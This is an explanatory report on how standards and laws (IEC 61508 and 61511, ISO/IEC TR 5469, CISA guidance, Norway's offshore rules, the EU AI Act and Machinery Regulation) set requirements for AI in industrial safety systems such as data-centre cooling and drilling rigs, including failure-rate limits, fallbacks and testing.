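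A supplier may offer an F1 score of 0.98 as evidence that its hazard detector is ready for a plant. The plant's engineers could ask the supplier to train the detector on data up to a fixed date and predict hazards over the following three months, while the plant's owner withholds the records for those months. This would show how many hazards the detector missed and how many false alarms it raised at their own plant, though three months may contain no serious hazard. If the supplier declines, the engineers have only the F1 score, which might mostly measure overlap between training and test samples.

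## What standards, regulators and law require

A plant owner can buy from someone else if a supplier refuses to test its hazard detector on the plant's withheld records. Whether anyone can compel the test depends on the legal force of the document that requires it. Laws and regulations bind the companies they cover. A standard such as IEC 61508 is voluntary until a law, regulator or contract requires a company to follow it. Technical reports and government guidance are only advisory, though a buyer can write their recommendations into a contract.

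### Numerical limits for safety systems

The most precise requirements concern safety systems, and they predate today's AI. IEC 61508 covers electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants such as refineries. Both deal with safety functions, the individual tasks a safety instrumented system performs, such as shutting a valve when pressure passes a limit.

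Engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For functions that act only when the plant needs them, the levels correspond to these failure rates. The last column applies the rule of three to the upper limit of each level.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Successes in a row that would show it, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 |
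| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

A function that works continuously has a limit on its hourly rate of dangerous failures instead. Even SIL 1, the lowest level, requires less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. A single plant would have to run for 34 years without a failure to show that it meets this limit.

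Engineers don't use these figures as a pass-or-fail test for software, including AI systems. *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), the DNV review for Havtil, explains that engineers calculate the probability of random hardware faults only. For software, the standards prescribe methods of specification, design and testing strict enough that engineers treat the remaining risk as negligible. The DNV team accepts that this simplification is open to criticism.

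A neural network fits these methods badly because it learns its behaviour from data instead of following a detailed specification. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), mature functional safety standards don't yet deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

Most industrial AI therefore runs outside the safety functions, where two other limits apply. Markussen and colleagues report that engineers must assume a controller with no SIL will have a dangerous undetected fault more often than once in ten years. If a protective barrier depends on a person acting, the standards recommend assuming that it reduces risk by at most a factor of ten.

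Suppose an AI controller without a SIL has exactly one dangerous fault in ten years. The crew can step in, and an independent automatic shutdown reduces the risk by a factor of 100:

accidents per year = dangerous faults per year ÷ (crew's factor × shutdown's factor)

= 0.1 ÷ (10 × 100) = 0.0001, or one in 10,000 years

Without the automatic shutdown, the calculation gives one accident in 100 years, which is far too often if the accident is a blowout. Improving the AI doesn't change this result, because a supplier can't claim fewer than 0.1 dangerous faults a year, even with a million simulated hours and an excellent benchmark score.

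For a new AI controller, even 0.1 dangerous faults a year may be optimistic. By the rule of three, it would take 30 years of failure-free operation to show that the controller has less than one dangerous fault in ten years. The limit restricts how reliable engineers can claim the controller is, but it isn't evidence that the controller is that reliable.

The calculation also depends on the barriers being independent. Markussen and colleagues point out that a manual override isn't independent if its software runs on the same hardware as the AI. Many plants probably have an override button on the same screen and server as the system it is meant to stop.

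### Where ISO/IEC TR 5469 places an AI system

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the report that notes these gaps, is an attempt to fill some of them. Its advice is not binding. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adopts the same text as an Indian Standard and includes an example scheme that classifies AI by its role in a safety system. The right-hand column here adds illustrations from cooling and drilling.

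| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, where it can make automated decisions | Closes the blowout preventer when it detects a kick |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, without automated decisions | Checks whether a shutdown sensor is healthy |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while developing the safety system | Helps engineers write or test the shutdown logic |
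| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Picks setpoints that make emergency cooling start more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Writes daily reports on an isolated computer |

The scheme also sorts the technology itself into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, and no methods are yet known that reduce the risk of Class III technology enough. Deep neural networks usually belong to Class II or III. All three classes can be used at Level D, but a Class III system has no accepted route to approval at any other level.

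TR 5469 gives, as its example of level C, an AI technique that changes how often the safety system has to act. A data-centre cooling controller that saves energy by running closer to the temperature limit does this. That puts it at level C, even if a separate thermostat protects the hall and the operator would prefer level D. At level C, the scheme allows learning only during development, so a controller like BCOOLER, which retrained every day, would not fit. Its owner would have to freeze the model or separate it much more thoroughly from the safety function.

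On data sufficiency, the report is more useful than most. It starts from the plant's hazards and poses four questions, which for a chiller failure would be roughly these:

- Do the data include a chiller failure at all?
- Do the test data cover the reasonable variations, such as a failure at high load or in a heatwave?
- Are the examples of each variation numerous and diverse enough?
- Do the model's answers stay stable under the small differences in input that engineers expect?

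It doesn't say how many examples are enough. That depends partly on how much risk reduction the plant needs. The rule of three can turn a target miss rate into a number of test cases, but the engineers have to justify the target themselves.

TR 5469 describes failsafe modes that use a conventional backup controller, a supervisor that keeps the AI's actions within limits, or several models that vote. It advises developers of a monitor to consider which AI faults it detects, how those faults show up in operation, how different monitors perform on benchmarks, and what the plant does after the monitor detects a fault. For robustness, the report refers to the methods in ISO/IEC 24029. Engineers set the pass marks for each application and can defend them in an assurance case.

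The report has no clause on standard input formats. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an extension of the report's designs that adds an input guard and a mandatory monitor of the AI's inputs, internal processes and outputs. Such a guard would probably still miss swapped labels on two sensors.

ISO and IEC are now developing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440. The British standards body BSI says it is needed because existing standards don't fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. Part 1 will set requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. BSI's published scope also includes how security threats can affect safety.

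Part 3 of TS 22440, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* project listing. Once published, TS 22440 will give buyers a firmer document than TR 5469 to cite in contracts, but it will still be voluntary.

### The December 2025 guidance on operational technology

The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC is also voluntary, and its disclaimer says it imposes no requirements. It touches on all four needs, mostly by setting goals. The agencies advise plants to use their operators' knowledge to build comprehensive datasets, but acknowledge that rare safety-related cases are hard to capture. They also warn that older equipment often lacks standardised data formats, but don't recommend a format.

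The agencies' advice on failsafe modes is more concrete. Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and the owner should set the thresholds at which this happens. Plants should also add the new ways the AI can fail to their existing safety procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. The agencies don't specify how quickly the plant must switch or how long the fallback must last.

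Testing should begin on separate infrastructure and move to more realistic equipment, including hardware in the loop, before the AI goes into production. The agencies do not specify a pass mark or a benchmark.

In a fictional example from the guidance, a company wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. Its targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. The data transfer may use at most 80% of the network's bandwidth. But the company requires only that false alarms be "rare", so it couldn't tell whether the alarm rate was acceptable. A limit of one false alarm per generator per year would be a usable requirement.

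CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend contract terms that require suppliers to disclose the AI features in their products and to warn customers if they find that the AI can give improper advice. The terms should also give the operator control over when AI features are switched off. Such terms are enforceable once both parties sign them, even though the guidance isn't. This may be the quickest way for a plant to get binding requirements, but a small operator may lack the bargaining power to insist on them.

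### Norway's offshore rules

Havtil's regulations are binding but mostly set goals. Markussen and colleagues summarise the parts that matter for AI. A single fault must not lead to unacceptable consequences. If a subsystem fails, the system must enter or maintain a safe state. Barriers must be independent, and operators must be able to tell what condition the barriers are in. A company that introduces new technology must set criteria for its development, testing and use.

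Separate guidelines recommend standards for meeting these rules, including IEC 61508 and 61511 for safety functions. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but a company that follows them can normally assume it complies, while one that chooses another method must document that its method is at least as good. Most companies therefore follow the guidelines.

This arrangement works less well for AI because the petroleum industry had no AI-specific guideline when DNV reported in December 2024. The recommended method for qualifying new technology was designed mainly for physical components. Each company had to work out its own criteria, and companies differ in how much risk they accept. DNV recommended that the industry write joint guidelines.

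The rules can also make AI more expensive than it first appears. According to DNV, if AI in a control or advisory function leaves a driller unable to tell when to activate a barrier, the company may need to automate the activation, which means more sensors and more complex safety logic. This cost can arise even if the AI is separate from the safety system.

Engineers usually check a software update by rerunning old tests and looking for changed results. But some AI systems give different answers to the same input, so a changed result doesn't necessarily mean the update broke something. DNV left this problem for further work. One option would be to repeat each test many times and compare failure rates, though by the rule of three that could take hundreds of runs per test.

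Havtil has since explained its position in *AI requires a holistic perspective*, an interview in its own journal. Torleif Husebø, its head of process integrity, said that the regulations "hold up well" when applied to AI, but that standards still needed work. Havtil meets frequently with operators, drilling contractors and suppliers, and directly supervises how they introduce AI.

Husebø distinguishes decision support, where most of the industry's AI is used, from systems directly connected to safety, such as emergency shutdown. He also warned that software for optimising drilling is only a small step from having a safety-critical impact. The strict standards begin to apply once software has that impact. Havtil gives no count of inspections or findings, so it is hard to judge how closely it examines systems nearing that point.

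### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is binding law, but Articles 10 and 15 apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These articles mainly concern the provider, which is usually the supplier but can be a plant owner that builds its own system.

Article 10 requires the data for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and purpose the provider intends for the system. Logs from a hall in Norway would probably not be enough for a controller meant for Singapore. The article sets no minimum number of hours, sites or faults.

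"Sufficiently representative" is also an awkward test for rare faults, because a provider could literally meet it with almost no data on chiller failures. Article 10 partly deals with this by requiring providers to identify data gaps and consider how to address them.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Robustness may come from redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a failsafe mode is one way to comply rather than a separate duty. The provider must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance, but the provider chooses them. The Act doesn't name any benchmarks, though the European Commission is supposed to encourage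 their development.

Two other provisions of the Act come closest to addressing the need for standard formats. The instructions must specify the input data where appropriate, and an operator that controls the inputs must ensure they are relevant and representative. These requirements would help establish who was at fault after a sensor mix-up, but every supplier could still use its own format.

European standards might eventually set numerical requirements for these goals. When DNV wrote its report, the standards bodies had until the end of April 2025 to finish them. The EU has since postponed the Act's high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

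#### Is a cooling controller high-risk?

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Commercial data centres can count as critical digital infrastructure, though a company's private server room may not. It is less clear whether a cooling controller is a safety component.

The Act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Overheating can destroy servers, as in Tokyo, so a controller whose failure causes it seems to qualify. However, the Act's introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it but aren't necessary for it to function, such as a fire-alarm control system in a cloud computing centre. A data centre can't function without cooling, so on this reading an ordinary cooling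 controller wouldn't be a safety component. The introductory text isn't binding, but courts use such passages to interpret the law.

An AI monitor that detects overheating and triggers emergency cooling is therefore more clearly high-risk than the AI that normally runs the cooling. It is uncertain whether an energy-saving controller is high-risk, and a supplier would be unwise to assume that it is exempt. Even when a system on the infrastructure list is high-risk, its provider normally assesses compliance without an outside body.

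How the Act applies to advisory systems is also uncertain. The Act exempts some listed systems if they don't materially influence decisions, for example because they only do preparatory work. Markussen and colleagues call advisory, planning and monitoring systems a possible grey area. If operators accept nearly every recommendation, it would be hard to argue that the system has no material influence.

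#### Is AI on an oil rig high-risk?

The infrastructure list names the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not oil, so AI that controls mud pressure in an oil exploration well is not on it, although a blowout can kill people. DNV interprets the list as covering AI that could interrupt gas deliveries, as well as traditional safety systems. AI on a platform that exports gas could therefore be covered, but AI on a rig drilling a new well in the same field probably isn't, because the well doesn't supply gas yet.

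Havtil's rules, by contrast, focus on safety and set no strict requirements for systems that affect only production. A fault that stops gas exports without endangering the crew could therefore matter more under the AI Act than under the Norwegian offshore rules. But Norway is outside the EU, so the Act takes effect in Norwegian law only through the European Economic Area agreement.

AI can also be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, this applies when the AI is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or is itself such a product, and the product needs a third-party assessment before sale. DNV notes that these laws include the ones on machinery and on equipment for explosive atmospheres, which both matter offshore. But both laws exclude mobile offshore units and the equipment on board, so they may cover a fixed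 platform but probably not a floating rig doing similar work.

An existing AI system also becomes subject to all the high-risk requirements if someone uses it for a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A plant operator that bought software to write maintenance reports and then let it trigger gas shutdowns could become responsible for data and tests it never saw.

### The Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside assessment for safety components that use machine learning to change their own behaviour. The requirement clearly covers a safety monitor that keeps learning in use, but it is less clear whether it covers a network that stops learning before sale.

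The regulation also requires manufacturers to set the limits of safety functions during the risk assessment, and the machine must not be able to change those limits as it learns. Software-based safety systems must allow data about their safety decisions to be recorded and must keep the data for a year. An inspector can easily check this requirement, and the records would help answer some questions that SINTEF's incident study had to leave open, at least for machinery on land.

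Chillers and pumps are machines, but software that chooses their setpoints isn't a safety component merely because it controls them. The Machinery Regulation therefore covers an AI guard on a single machine more fully than a supervisory controller for a whole plant. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act changed more than the dates, so suppliers need to check the current text of both laws before relying on the 2023 and 2024 versions.

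### The four needs compared

The next table compares the documents. "Goal" means that the document describes a desired result without a measurable limit.

| Document | Force | Enough data | Standard input format | Failsafe mode | Robustness tests and benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and ASD's ACSC guidance | Voluntary | Goal | Names the problem only | Goal: return to conventional or manual control | Order of tests, but no pass mark or benchmark |
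| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Advice | Four questions, no amounts | Not covered | Several designs, no response times | Methods, with pass marks set case by case |
| IEC 61508 and 61511 | Voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract adopts them | No limit for training data | Not covered | Measurable: SILs and limits on what engineers may claim | Strict software process, but no AI benchmark |
| Havtil's regulations | Binding offshore in Norway | Company sets the criteria | Not covered | Goal: safe state after a failure, with independent barriers | Company sets the criteria |
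| EU AI Act | Binding for high-risk systems from the postponed dates | Goal | Supplier specifies its own inputs | Goal: backup is one option | Supplier sets thresholds and states accuracy |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding for covered machinery from January 2027 | No limit for training data | Not covered | Fixed limits on safety functions | Outside assessment for some learning safety components |

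Nearly all the measurable limits apply to the protective systems around the AI rather than to the AI itself. This is a sensible place to start, because engineers know how to test a shutdown valve and don't yet know how to show that a neural network almost never fails. But it leaves few measurable limits to check against when a plant relies mainly on the AI or on a person watching it.

Standard input formats get the least attention, although suppliers reported this need most often in ISO/IEC TR 24030. Regulators may see formats as a commercial matter, despite the safety risk from swapped labels and wrong units. None of the documents in the table requires Brick, Standard 223P or D-WIS.

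### Fixed rules or safety arguments?

A regulator could respond to these gaps with fixed rules, such as a minimum number of test cases or a maximum time to switch to the fallback. Such rules are quick to inspect and the same for every company. They also protect a plant from a supplier that can write a persuasive argument for a weak product. Strigini observes that expensive safety analyses are often wrong, which is a good reason to keep some limits that companies can't avoid by submitting a safety argument.

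Fixed rules work badly when the right requirement depends on the plant. A fallback that takes 60 seconds may be safe in a data hall with chilled-water storage but too slow in a dense hall without it. A rule to stop all equipment if the AI fails would be easy to enforce, but it could cause a kick on a drilling rig. A ban on AI in safety functions could also prevent useful additions. For example, DNV suggests that AI might one day activate a safety function that only a person can activate today, with the person still able to act.

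Goal-based regulation avoids these problems by stating what must be safe and leaving the company to show how. It also needs updating less often, so Havtil doesn't expect to rewrite its regulations for each new technology. Britain takes a similar approach. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) explains in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that companies normally show safety by following recognised standards, but can argue from first principles where none exist. Because AI development doesn't follow the methods in conventional safety standards, the IET expects companies to fill the gap with other safety arguments. It proposes ten "pillars" for an assurance case, including data, human factors and maintenance.

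The Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's nuclear regulator, also relies on safety cases. In a 2024 paper with its Canadian and US counterparts, it characterised uses of AI by the consequences of a failure and how autonomously the AI acts. On that basis, a cooling controller for an ordinary server hall has high autonomy and moderate consequences, while software that advises on well control has low autonomy and potentially severe consequences. This helps a regulator decide which uses to scrutinise most closely, but it doesn't establish how much evidence is enough.

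The weakness of goal-based rules is that someone has to judge the argument, so a regulator needs specialists who understand both the AI and the plant, and there may not be many of them. Companies also need to know what will satisfy the regulator before they spend money on a system. Without shared guidelines, each company has to build its case from scratch, and two regulators or inspectors might reach different conclusions about similar evidence.

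Older fields already combine the two approaches. British nuclear guidance relied on safety cases but, as Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993, still capped the reliability that anyone could claim for safety-critical software. IEC 61511 similarly limits claims for ordinary controllers. Such caps stop an optimistic argument from replacing an independent barrier, without prescribing the plant's design.

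AI in industrial plants seems to need the same mixture. Regulators could require a few things everywhere: a fallback that doesn't share sensors or hardware with the AI, a test of that fallback with the AI disabled, and a record of every takeover. The amount of data, the list of faults and the time allowed for a switch would belong in the plant's own assurance case. The main objection is that separate sensors and regular tests are expensive for a small plant with little at stake. A regulator could exempt systems whose worst failure is a higher energy bill, provided the owner can show that nothing worse can happen.
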